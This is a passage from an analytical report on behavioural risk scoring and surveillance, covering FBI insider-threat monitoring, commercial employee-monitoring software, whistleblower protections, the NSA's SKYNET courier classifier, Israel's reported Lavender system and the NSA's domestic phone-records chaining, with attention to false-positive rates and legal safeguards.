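The Justice Department's service also includes an anonymous tip line for staff. The task force hopes that trained employees will act as an early warning system, and it cites espionage cases in which colleagues admitted after an arrest that they had noticed something. In *HBEE*, Ferrel (2026) simulated a workplace to test how well peer suspicion identifies an insider. A language model played 100 employees, who posted messages in five chat channels over 100 rounds and could each name a colleague as a suspect. In most runs, one employee was secretly trying to steal information. The suspicions formed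 a graph that linked each employee to anyone they suspected.

Ferrel had predicted in writing that insiders would attract more suspicion than innocent colleagues, but they attracted less. After 60 rounds, the median insider had no colleagues who suspected them, while the median innocent had two. Of the 100 runs, 95 were valid. The comparison used 40 insiders and 20 innocents, with the innocents drawn from separate runs that had no insider. The simulation also failed its realism check, because its messages were spread far more evenly between people than those in Enron's real email records, and Ferrel does not claim that the result holds in real offices. The evidence is weak, but it gives some reason not to treat the number of tips about a person as a measure of guilt.

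### From SureView to the FBI's suite

SureView, the program that supplied PRODIGAL's data, has changed hands several times. Raytheon merged its cybersecurity products with those of Websense and renamed the business Forcepoint. *Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024) traces the later deals. In 2017 Forcepoint bought RedOwl, which made software that scores employees' behaviour and had received investment from the CIA's venture capital firm. Raytheon sold Forcepoint to a private equity firm in 2020. In late 2023 another private equity firm paid $2.45 billion for the part that serves the US government and renamed it Everfox.

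In September 2025 the FBI placed a one-year order with Everfox worth up to $4.8 million after receiving a single bid, according to HigherGov. That autumn it asked vendors what they could offer for its insider threat programme. A summary of the request, the FBI's *RFI-User Activity Monitoring and Behavioral Analytics Solution* (2025), mentions recordings of whole computer sessions that an analyst can replay like video, adjustable risk scores, and alerts with explanations. In December 2025 the FBI gave Everfox a five-year contract worth $7 million, The Cipher Brief reported.

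In its fiscal 2027 budget request, dated March 2026, the FBI asks for $11.4 million to run the suite. That is more for one year than the whole Everfox contract, presumably because it also covers hosting, storage and expert support. One part of the suite is a recorder for "capturing and analyzing all employee activity", which alerts analysts to events such as unauthorised access to sensitive files. The other scores behaviour on every device the FBI manages and looks for "anomalous and high-risk user activity".

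A further $7 million would pay for watermarking software that puts a visible or hidden mark in emails and common types of document. If a photograph of someone's screen appeared in a newspaper, investigators could use the mark to trace it to one employee or a small group. The FBI says the overall aim is to "eliminate unauthorized disclosures", and also mentions preventing workplace violence.

The money for monitoring appears under the heading "Transparency of Government and Promoting Public Trust", alongside money for answering freedom of information requests. FBI Director Patel used the same headings in his Senate testimony, listing $31 million to promote transparency and $19 million to help prevent insider threats. The $31 million includes the monitoring suite and the watermarks, and the $19 million is for vetting.

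The budget request gives no detection rate or false positive rate, but the number of analysts gives a rough idea of the workload the FBI could handle. In September 2025 the FBI placed an order worth up to $18.2 million over five and a half years for "insider threat analytical support" in Huntsville, Alabama, according to HigherGov. A notice under the same contract number on BidPulsar, another procurement site, appears to describe this team. It lists 17 regular posts, including a manager who also works as an analyst, and eight more for busy periods.

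PRODIGAL's main general-purpose detector had to flag nearly 4% of innocent user-days to catch about three-quarters of the malicious ones. If an agency with 35,000 employees, roughly the size of the FBI, scored each of them every working day, the 17 people would receive about 1,300 false flags a day at that rate, or nearly 80 each. Reducing this to ten each would require a false positive rate of about 0.5%, and the detector would presumably miss many more real cases. The FBI may well do better with rules that look for specific acts, such as opening a restricted case file. Those rules are also much easier to explain to the person flagged than a score for unusual behaviour.

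### Does an order about classified information cover every leak?

The FBI justifies the suite by citing Executive Order 13587, which it says mandates monitoring on "all FBI networks". An opinion column in The Cipher Brief in May 2026 argues instead that the FBI is using an order about classified information to look for leaks of every kind. The columnist had read the budget after a Senate hearing on 12 May, at which Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Patel whether he had ordered polygraph tests to find the sources of news stories about his own conduct. Patel replied that the FBI has had an internal review process for "any and all leaks" for 30 years.

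The column's one error is to describe the order as a defence against outside hackers, when the text in the Federal Register sets up a government-wide programme against insiders. Its main point still holds, because the order covers only classified networks and the information on them. The National Insider Threat Task Force, which interprets the order, writes that its standards do not specifically require monitoring of unclassified networks. The Navy's budget documents, in an extract on HigherGov, also describe the duty as monitoring classified networks.

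The FBI has some good replies. The order defines the programme as covering insider threats, "including" the protection of classified information, and that word leaves room for other threats. The minimum standards require employees to agree in writing that the agency may monitor them on any of its networks, classified or not. Separate cybersecurity rules require federal agencies to keep audit logs on unclassified systems. An unclassified FBI file can still contain an informant's name or the date of a planned search, so a leak could get someone killed.

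Other agencies are also moving in this direction. According to HigherGov, in August 2025 the Air Force gave Everfox an order worth up to $3.5 million for a monitoring pilot in the Space Force, apparently on the military's unclassified network. The Air Force awarded the order without competition, saying that disclosing its needs would compromise national security.

The FBI probably has the power to monitor its unclassified networks, but the 2011 order does not require it to do so. Because the monitoring is a choice, the FBI has to defend it, and Congress can reasonably ask which leaks justify recording everyone and whether those include embarrassing stories about the director. The order does not settle this. Section 7(d) contains a form of purpose limitation, but it binds only the central committees and the task force, not the agencies that do the monitoring.

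### Record checks are a different kind of alert

Officials often discuss behaviour scoring together with continuous vetting, which works differently. Continuous vetting checks the names of people with security clearances against records such as arrests, debts and bankruptcies, and sends an alert when a new record appears. The FBI wants $18.9 million and 72 new posts to bring its vetting up to the current federal standard. The sum includes $2.7 million for its continuous vetting tool, which also shares information with other agencies, and $350,000 for checks of public social media.

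The Defense Department was testing such checks on about 100,000 people by April 2015, the Federation of American Scientists reported. In an earlier, smaller pilot, checks on 3,370 Army personnel found unreported derogatory information about roughly 22% of them, Brian Prioletti, an intelligence official, told a House subcommittee in November 2013. The Army suspended or revoked the clearances of 3% of the personnel checked, or about one in seven of those with new information against them, because the information was serious enough.

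These figures don't measure the accuracy of behaviour scores. An arrest is a fact that can be checked, and an employee can show that the record belongs to someone else with the same name, but a score for unusual logins has no comparable fact behind it. Even the one-in-seven figure doesn't measure how many threats the checks found, because someone can lose a clearance over debt without being a spy.

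The federation suggested that the most effective way to limit the insider threat may be to have fewer insiders. The Defense Department eliminated 800,000 clearances between fiscal 2013 and mid-2015. If detectors wrongly flag 1% of innocent people, monitoring 800,000 fewer people with the same software means 8,000 fewer false flags.

### What ordinary employers can buy

Private companies can buy much of the same technology. Christl, a researcher at Cracked Labs in Vienna, examined manuals, training videos and marketing for products from Forcepoint and Microsoft. Microsoft's Purview looks for risky employees and scans their communications, and its Sentinel collects security logs from across a company. Christl's sources show what the products can do, but he acknowledges that it remains largely unclear how employers set them up.

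| | Forcepoint | Microsoft Purview and Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Logins, programs, files, websites, searches, emails, chats, calls, door badges, keystrokes, screens | Files, websites, emails, chats, call and meeting transcripts, door badges, performance reviews, screens, plus logs from products such as Zoom, Salesforce and SAP |
| Inferences on offer | Financial distress, "decreased productivity", negative sentiment, plans to leave | "Risky browser usage", offensive language, a "predisposition" to break company policy |
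| Employees the vendor singles out | "Disgruntled employees" after a fight with the boss; "internal activists" who leak to journalists | "Disgruntled employees" with poor reviews, a demotion or a coming dismissal |

Both vendors' products turn these records into a continuously updated risk score for each employee, rank the staff by score and alert an investigator to those at the top. The investigator can review a person's past activity. Sentinel can search up to seven years of logs, accept alerts from Purview and put chosen employees on a watchlist.

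Microsoft's focus on disgruntled employees makes some sense, because people who are about to leave have a motive to take files. But a motive is very weak evidence when thieves are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom ten are thieves and 1,000 have had a poor review, and suppose a poor review triples the chance that someone is a thief. Then two or three of the 1,000 are thieves, or about one in 400. The other 399 in every 400 receive extra scrutiny because their manager marked them down. If the manager was wrong or malicious, the software carries the bad rating into a security file.

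The phrase "internal activists", from a 2017 Forcepoint presentation, directly raises the problem of repurposing. Christl also reproduces a September 2020 Amazon job advertisement for an intelligence analyst who would work on topics including "labor organizing threats against the company". According to the advertisement, the analyst would use Amazon's own data and should have experience with large data analytics software. Amazon withdrew the advertisement after Christl drew attention to it on Twitter, and told reporters that the posting was an error and misdescribed the job. The case shows that someone at a very large employer listed union organising as a threat for an analyst to track, though it doesn't show that Amazon used a product like Purview to look for organisers.

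Purview makes it technically easy to change the aim of monitoring in this way. It can scan messages for bribery, insider trading, harassment, profanity and "workplace collusion", and an employer can train a new classifier by supplying samples of the text it wants to find. A bank has a legal duty to look for insider trading, but a few dozen emails about a pay campaign would serve as samples just as well. Christl accepts that companies must protect themselves against attacks and theft, and that the law often requires it. He objects to using the same profile of a person for security, discipline and performance. He reports that Microsoft recommends that customers scan all employee communications at least for harassment or discrimination, a worthy aim that still subjects everyone's messages to scanning.

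The products have changed since Christl examined them. His account of Forcepoint ends in late 2023, around the time of the split, so it doesn't describe what Everfox now supplies to the FBI. The commercial business continues under the Forcepoint name. Microsoft has since extended Purview to cover what employees type into AI assistants.

### Whistleblowers

Suppose Ana finds invoices that suggest fraud. At seven in the evening she opens 40 files that she rarely uses and copies them to a USB stick. She could then take the stick to an inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, or sell it to a competitor. Her logs and anomaly score are the same whether she is a whistleblower or a thief.

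The National Insider Threat Task Force distinguishes whistleblowing from leaking by whether the law allows the recipient to receive the information. A lawyer who knows the facts can apply this rule, but software often can't identify the recipient. Even a lawyer has to know which law applies. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some long flights. Agency regulations forbade the disclosure but no statute did, so the whistleblower law protected him. FBI employees come under a separate statute that protects disclosures to supervisors, inspectors general, Congress and a few others, but not to the press. An FBI employee could therefore be fired for a call to a reporter that might be protected at another agency.

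An agency could set its software to ignore messages to inspectors general, Congress and lawyers. That would be worth doing, but it would not cover the USB stick, and a tool that records screens would still capture Ana's complaint as she drafted it.

Employee monitoring can go wrong, as it did at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2010 the agency suspected a group of its scientists of leaking confidential information about medical devices. The scientists had complained to Congress, among others, that the agency was approving unsafe devices. The FDA used commercial monitoring software to take screenshots, log keystrokes and copy emails on the computers of five of the scientists. According to a *New York Times* report of July 2012, the operation collected about 80,000 pages, including messages to congressional staff, lawyers and the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints.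 The details became public because a contractor had mistakenly put the documents on an open website.

The FDA replied that it had monitored only people it suspected of leaking trade secrets, which the law requires it to protect. This may have been its real motive, and it is why section 7(e) offers limited protection. The section forbids programmes to seek out lawful disclosures, but an agency that records a lawful complaint while looking for a leak can argue that it was not seeking the complaint. Managers chose the five scientists, not an anomaly detector, but a system like the FBI's would already hold such recordings of every employee before anyone came under suspicion.

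In January 2016, several whistleblower groups asked the intelligence agencies' inspector general to investigate whether insider threat programmes had targeted whistleblowers, the Federation of American Scientists reported.

In 2025 and 2026 the concern has been that staff will stop communicating. Just Security's *What U.S. Federal Employees Should Know About Workplace Surveillance* advises civil servants not to expect privacy if they use work devices to plan protests or blow the whistle, and to keep personal email off those devices. It adds that President Trump has dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who would normally receive whistleblowers' complaints, and that more people may leak on social media as a result. This advice from a legal website doesn't measure how many people have stopped communicating, but it does suggest that monitoring could push disclosures away from lawful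 channels and towards the public ones that the FBI wants to close.

Caution also affects the scores. One of PRODIGAL's later detectors treated a shrinking number of contacts as a warning sign. An employee who followed the advice and moved her private conversations to her own phone would produce that pattern in the office logs.

### How much the safeguards protect

The usual first safeguard is to hide names during review. Christl notes that employers can choose whether to use pseudonyms in these products. A reviewer who sees only "user 4471" can't act on a grudge or favour a friend. But like PRODIGAL's codes, pseudonyms give only limited protection. A reviewer who opens a screen recording can see the employee's name at the top of every email.

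Separating roles protects against a different abuse. The minimum standards restrict the data to insider threat staff, and the FBI asked vendors for controls that require more than one person's authorisation. The task force also recommends keeping the details of the monitoring from the IT department, whose staff have the widest access and so need to be monitored too. These rules make it harder for a single analyst to read an ex-husband's messages. They offer much less protection against an improper request from the head of the agency, because everyone who must approve it works for that person.

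The remaining check is to audit the monitors. Oversight reviews are compulsory, but the agency head designates the reviewers. The National Insider Threat Task Force recommends reviewers from outside the programme and reports that some agencies arrange to review each other. It adds that "several" programmes have supervisors, peers or outsiders check what the analysts look at. That is a small share of more than 97 programmes, given that the practice could catch most of the abuses in this field. Inspectors general are well suited to this work, so the dismissals of 2025 are a loss here too.

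In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which staff elect to represent them, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The council can insist that the employer leave performance reviews out of the risk score, or that a council member be present when someone reveals the employee behind a pseudonym. Its power depends on its members understanding the product, and many workplaces have no council. FBI employees have nothing similar, because the federal labour law that gives other civil servants collective bargaining rights excludes the FBI.

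European courts also place limits on employers. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect an engineer's right to private life. In 2007 his employer had recorded his Yahoo Messenger conversations for about a week, including messages to his brother and his fiancée. The company then dismissed him for private use of the account, which he had opened at its request to answer customers. The Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring, what specific reason justified it, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. National courts must now weigh these questions, along with how much the employer read, the consequences for the employee and the safeguards in place.

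In the US, the legality of monitoring depends almost entirely on warning users. The minimum standards require a banner on government networks, and the task force advises that it tell users they have no expectation of privacy and consent to monitoring. The European test starts with whether the employer gave a warning, but an employer that did so must still justify the monitoring.

The European test can favour the employer. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras over supermarket tills, without any warning to the cashiers, because the manager had already found serious losses that suggested theft, and filmed a small area for only ten days. Software that scores a whole workforce every day, before anyone suspects a crime, would be much harder to defend on those grounds.

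## Scoring phone users as militants: SKYNET and Lavender

The engineer in *Bărbulescu* knew who had read his messages and could go to court. People scored by a foreign intelligence agency rarely find out, and the consequences of a mistake can be far worse than losing a job. In 2012, under a program called SKYNET, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was scoring about 55 million phones in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled that of al-Qaeda's couriers. Al-Qaeda's leaders relied on couriers to stay off the phone, and the CIA had found Osama bin Laden in 2011 by tracking one of these couriers. Most public knowledge of SKYNET comes from two slide presentations that Edward Snowden leaked.

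### What SKYNET measured

The main presentation is the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), subtitled *Courier Detection via Machine Learning*. It starts from the question of whether analysts can use a handful of couriers' phones to find others that "behave similarly". The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, reported that the phone records came from Pakistan's large phone companies, but how the NSA got the records is unclear.

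The analysts used only metadata, from which they computed 80 features for each phone, covering its owner's daily routine, contacts and travel. For instance, they counted the different masts each handset connected to and found that couriers travelled more than most Pakistanis. The second presentation, *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*, lists other signs of interest, such as overnight trips, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and phones that only receive calls. It also lists people who travel together or share contacts. One sample query searches for anyone who has gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and for the people they call on arrival.

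The courier search looked for strangers who used their phones in similar ways. It did not use contact chaining, the method the NSA applied to phone records inside the United States, which collects everyone within a set number of hops of a known number. The surveillance blog emptywheel, in *How the NSA Connection Chains without Calls*, calls the courier method another form of chaining, in which habits of movement connect people who may never have called each other. The similarity links in the 2019 insider threat detector worked on the same principle.

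### Seven phones and a random forest

The analysts first tried averaging the features of the known courier phones and scoring every other phone by its distance from that average. To catch half the couriers this way, they would have had to flag at least 20% of innocent users.

They got much better results from a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. One tree might check whether a phone used more than 30 masts in a week, then whether it made fewer than two calls a day, and then classify it as "courier" or "not courier". The software picks the questions that best separate the labelled examples. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its examples too closely, so the software builds hundreds, each from a different random sample of phones, and considers only a few randomly chosen features for each question. A phone's score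 is the share of trees that classify it as "courier". If 430 trees out of 500 do, the score is 0.86.

The NSA had seven known courier phones. For each one, the analysts trained a random forest to tell the other six from ordinary Pakistani phones, then checked how high the held-out phone scored. For comparison, they scored 100,000 phones chosen at random and treated them all as innocent. This was reasonable because couriers are so rare that the sample probably contained none.

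With the cut-off set to catch half the couriers, the forest wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones, or about 180 of the 100,000. To find more training examples, the analysts searched NSA intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the phone numbers, removed landlines, and kept the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, or about eight phones in 100,000.

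They also ran the classifier on all 55 million phones and counted how many of the top scorers the NSA had already "tasked", or chosen for surveillance.

| Method | False alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | Mean reciprocal rank | Tasked phones in top 500 | Tasked phones in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Distance from average courier | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
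| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with phones from reports | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by each held-out courier's position in the list, so higher is better. The extra training data made the forest slightly worse on this measure. The NSA's closing slide shows the second forest's false alarm rate, which was the better of the two, next to the first forest's mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10.

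### What the rates mean for 55 million phones

Across 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18% produces about 99,000 false flags, and a rate of 0.008% produces about 4,400. The number of people flagged would be somewhat lower because some own several phones. Precision depends on the number of real couriers, which nobody outside the agencies knows. If there were 100, the forest with the 0.008% rate would catch 50 of them among about 4,450 flagged phones, a precision of 1.1%. At the 0.18% rate, precision would be 0.05%.

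Couriers would still be about 6,000 times more common among the users of those 4,450 phones than in the whole population, which makes the list very useful to an agency looking for leads. The analysts also seem to have started with the top 500 rather than everyone above a cut-off.

The analysts took the 21 tasked phones in the top 500 as a sign that they were "on the right track". This is weaker evidence than it seems. The figure for random order implies that the NSA was already monitoring roughly 70,000 of the 55 million phones, so the monitored phones belonged to many kinds of people. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the top hits includes members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The analysts also don't mention removing the training phones before they counted. Phones from NSA reports on couriers were presumably often under surveillance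 already, so some of the 21 may be phones the forest was trained on.

### The journalist near the top of the list

The NSA showcased the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. Its analysts thought the phone probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide about him shows his photograph and a watch list number, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera". Zaidan told The Intercept that he had "absolutely" never belonged to either group.

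Zaidan's job is enough to explain the score. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and covered the wedding of bin Laden's son. A reporter who covers militants travels between the big cities and the north-west, stays overnight, uses airports and shares some of the militants' contacts. He may also change phones to protect his sources. Zaidan had also received recorded messages from bin Laden, one delivered by a man with a half-covered face, so he had dealt with actual couriers. Geoffrey King of the Committee to Protect Journalists said in CPJ's response (2015) that "anyone can end up fitting a 'suspicious' pattern" if the pool of data is big enough, and that journalists who move between many parts of society are especially exposed.

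This slide calls Zaydan a member of al-Qaeda without giving any evidence, and meeting couriers does not make someone a courier. The NSA did have an obvious reason to take an interest in him, because it was searching for bin Laden's couriers and they delivered tapes to him. Bin Laden himself wrote in 2010 that someone might be monitoring journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan".

Zaidan was already on the watch list when SKYNET scored him. He had a number in TIDE, a database of more than a million names that US intelligence agencies share, and the NSA declined to explain why. The classifier and the watch list could therefore appear to confirm each other even if both had singled him out because of his reporting. His phone may have been among the training examples, since a search of NSA reports for "courier" could easily have found him.

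"If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you," Zaidan said of the label in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015). He also feared that someone else might attack him and let the United States take the blame. Syrian state television had already accused him of working for al-Qaeda after he reported from rebel territory in 2012.

### Patrick Ball's criticism

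In February 2016 Ars Technica asked Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, to examine the slides. He objected mainly that the NSA had very few known terrorists to train and test a model on. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* quotes him as saying that if the agency had used the same records for training and testing, "their assessment of the fit is completely bullshit". He told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

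The harsher remark applies if the analysts tested the model on the same phones they used to train it. The slides show that they tested each courier phone on a forest trained without it, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also explains. The slides are ambiguous about the 100,000 random phones. A random forest classifies its own training examples almost perfectly, so if the same random phones served for training and testing, the false alarm rate on unfamiliar phones would be higher than 0.18% or 0.008%, and possibly much higher.

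Ball's point about the small number of couriers is harder to answer. Half of seven is three or four, so each false alarm rate depends on where a single phone ranked. Catching four out of seven is statistically compatible with a true detection rate between about 18% and 90%. The seven phones also may not be independent examples. They could all belong to one network, or two could belong to one man who changed SIM cards. Finding the seventh phone from the other six would then be much easier than finding a courier who worked for someone else.

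The phones from the reports increased the number of examples but lowered their quality. A phone could be included because an analyst had once mentioned its number in a report about couriers and its owner's travel looked interesting. A random forest trained on such phones partly learns what NSA analysts already found suspicious.

### Did the scores lead to strikes?

Neither presentation shows a score leading directly to a strike, but some readers concluded that SKYNET's scores determined the targets. The United States was bombing suspected militants in Pakistan when the analysts prepared the slides, and Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata".

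Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that a program like this selected targets by itself, and more likely that analysts and commanders combined metadata with other sources. Popular Science adds that the government was evidently not treating every match as a threat, citing 3,994 deaths from US drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004, far below 99,000. That argument is weaker against the later figure of 4,400 false flags, which is close to the death toll, but it would still be a mistake to treat those 4,400 as people the United States tried to kill.

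However, a score can do harm even when it is not the only basis for a decision. Just Security is concerned that analysis of contacts and habits may gradually replace the legal test, which depends on what a person has done and whether he is part of an armed group's fighting force. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon's law of war manual rejected that presumption at the time, and the Pentagon revised the manual only in 2023. A high SKYNET score could be enough to remove an analyst's doubt about someone the analyst already half suspects.

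The slides are good evidence that the NSA scored a large part of a country's population, most of whom nobody suspected of anything, and that it counted a journalist among its successes. They also suggest that the random forest could find phones resembling the few it was trained on. They contain far too little data to establish a false alarm rate for 55 million phones, and they can't show what happened to anyone on the list. The analysts themselves called the results preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done.

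### Lavender

According to *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an Israeli army system linked scores to strikes much more directly. Abraham wrote the article for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. Fortune (2024) could not verify what the officers said, and the army disputes it.

According to Abraham, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army fed it data on known militants, and it looked for people with similar features. These included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. In a war that displaced most of the population, many civilians will have changed address often too. Early in the war the system marked as many as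 37,000 people.

One source said that the team training Lavender had used the label "Hamas operative" loosely and applied it to civil defence workers, as Fortune also reports. Software trained on such examples will flag other civil defence workers as operatives.

About two weeks into the war, the army reportedly checked a sample of several hundred flagged people and found that around 90% were affiliated with Hamas. It then approved wide use of the lists. A 10% error rate means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged were flagged wrongly. That rate is a share of the people flagged, while the SKYNET rates are shares of innocent people. In a population of 2.3 million, 3,700 false flags make a false positive rate of about 0.16%, almost the same as SKYNET's first figure. Lavender's precision would be 90% and SKYNET's well under 1%, mostly because militants were far more common in Gaza than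 couriers in Pakistan.

Even the 90% figure depends on who counts as a member. The check compared the software's classifications with the army's own intelligence, and affiliation with Hamas is not in itself enough to make someone a lawful target. The Lieber Institute at West Point similarly points out that facial recognition, which may supply Lavender with data, can identify a person but cannot establish whether the law protects them from attack.

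One officer who reviewed targets, whom Abraham calls B., said that he spent about 20 seconds on each and approved dozens a day. At that pace, one person working 40 hours a week could review all 37,000 in about five weeks. B. said that he checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that he contributed nothing to the process except "a stamp of approval". His check would remove women flagged by mistake, but not a male nurse mistaken for a fighter. It would also miss cases the sources described in which a militant had given his phone to his son or brother.

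These officers described the early stage of the war, and B. said the checks had at first been more thorough. A separate estimate of civilian casualties came after the checks and before a strike, but it was meant to weigh the harm to bystanders, so it would not have corrected a mistake about the target.

The IDF denies almost all of this. In a response to *The Guardian*, which had advance access to the story, it says that it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It calls the supposed system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It also says that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm from each strike.

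UPI (2024) was unsure what distinction the army meant to draw, because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas's forces, which makes a database of supposed members effectively a list of potential targets. Abraham also cites a 2023 lecture in which the head of the data science centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described software that learned from known Hamas members and ranked other people by their similarity to them. The officer said the software had helped to find missile squad commanders in 2021, and emphasised that humans made the final decisions. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army has no such system, though it doesn't prove that reviewers took 20 seconds. The directives and B.'s account can both be accurate if officers did not follow the directives.

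Later reporting has added more about the pace of the bombing than about the accuracy of the scores. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that fast target generation made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Agency (2026), summarises some of the article's figures. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the army had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. By day 35 the army had announced 15,000. These totals suggest why a reviewer might have had only 20 seconds, but they include buildings, so they don't show how many people died because of a Lavender score.

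Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss a legal analysis of Lavender in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org. The analysis concludes that the system violates international humanitarian law. Any such finding must rely largely on what the officers and the army have said, because no outside body is publicly known to have inspected the software. The 10% error rate still comes only from unnamed sources, and the army has not published its own figure.

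### British agencies in 2026

The NSA marked its SKYNET slides for release to its partner agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. No leak on a similar scale has shown what those agencies run today. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study of the British agencies published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, finds that they appear to use AI to map relationships, track and predict movement, analyse sentiment and identify intelligence targets. The first two uses are close to what SKYNET did in 2012.

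The word "appear" matters because Privacy International acknowledges in the full report's summary that it had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what the tools can do. Some of the evidence comes from the heads of MI6 and the CIA, who wrote in 2024 that their services used AI for tasks ranging from summarising to finding key information in "a sea of data". Other evidence concerns funding, such as the extra £330 million over four years that the government gave in 2025 to a fund investing in technology for national security. None of this shows a false positive rate, or whether any British agency scores individuals.

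The study's legal findings are more reliable, because the laws are public. Britain has no general AI statute, so the limits on a detector would come mostly from data protection, human rights and equality law. Privacy International found that intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in all three. It says the Investigatory Powers Act, which governs interception and the agencies' large datasets, leaves serious gaps. Verdict reported that the agencies had lobbied for lighter rules on the personal data they use to train AI. In 2024 Parliament relaxed the controls on datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy.

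The agencies can reasonably argue for some secrecy, because a courier who knew which habits raise a score would change them. An agency therefore can't publish its features or tell people that it has flagged them. The Investigatory Powers Act also protects people by requiring a judge to approve the most intrusive warrants and an independent commissioner to inspect the agencies. The commissioner, Brian Leveson, has himself called for oversight to keep up. At a 2025 event covered by Computer Weekly, the concern was that AI could bring far more people into investigations than was previously possible.

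Agencies have good reason to keep the features secret, but that doesn't justify exempting the software from testing. An inspector with security clearance could check how many known positives an agency used, whether the test phones were separate from the training phones, and how long reviewers spent on each flag. Privacy International goes further and wants to ban some uses outright, especially automated decisions. Such a ban would need to define human review carefully, because otherwise an officer who approves each name in 20 seconds could satisfy it.

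## US domestic phone records: following links from a suspect

In 2013 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal agency whose five members had security clearance, began to examine the NSA's collection of domestic phone records. The NSA had started collecting the records in secret after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The public learned of the programme on 5 June 2013, when *The Guardian* published the first of Snowden's documents. Analysts using the domestic records started from a suspect's number and followed its links, whereas SKYNET looked for strangers with similar habits.

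### From one number to three hops

PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the NSA collected domestic phone records. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation, with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. From May 2006 the court relied on Section 215 to order certain phone companies to send the NSA nearly all their call records every day. Most of the records were of calls within the United States, including local ones. Each gave the two numbers, the date, the time and the duration, but no content or names. The government could find the name behind a number in a reverse directory or with a subpoena. The companies removed mobile phone locations before sending the records.

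Contact chaining then went as follows:

1. One of 22 designated NSA officials decided that there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a number was associated with terrorism. The number became a seed.
2. The software searched five years of records for every number in contact with the seed. These formed the first hop.
3. It did the same for each first-hop number, which gave the second hop, and again for each second-hop number, which gave the third.
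4. Analysts studied the results and reported numbers of interest to the FBI and other agencies.

SKYNET had no such test of suspicion. The NSA has always denied looking for patterns in the bulk American records themselves, and Electrospaces (2016), a blog about signals intelligence, found no sign that it did.

But the test applied only to the seed. The results of automated searches went into a second database, the "corporate store", which held the records of all calls within three hops of every approved number. According to an account quoted in emptywheel's *Ancient History*, analysts could search this store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even with numbers that nobody suspected, and could use methods other than contact chaining. Anyone within three hops of a suspect therefore lost the protection that the test was supposed to give.

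The NSA also did not always apply the test when it should have. In 2009 the government admitted to the surveillance court that the agency had been comparing each day's new records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had passed the test. PCLOB attributed such breaches to the programme's size and technical complexity, and found no significant intentional misuse.

### How quickly the count grows

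If everyone has $k$ contacts and no two people share any, three hops reach $k + k^2 + k^3$ numbers.

| Contacts per person | First hop | Second hop | Third hop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | 65,640 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,100 |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 8,000,000 | 8,040,200 |

If each person has 100 contacts, 99% of the people reached are at the third hop. Accomplices are least likely to be there, since people who plot together usually call each other directly or through one go-between.

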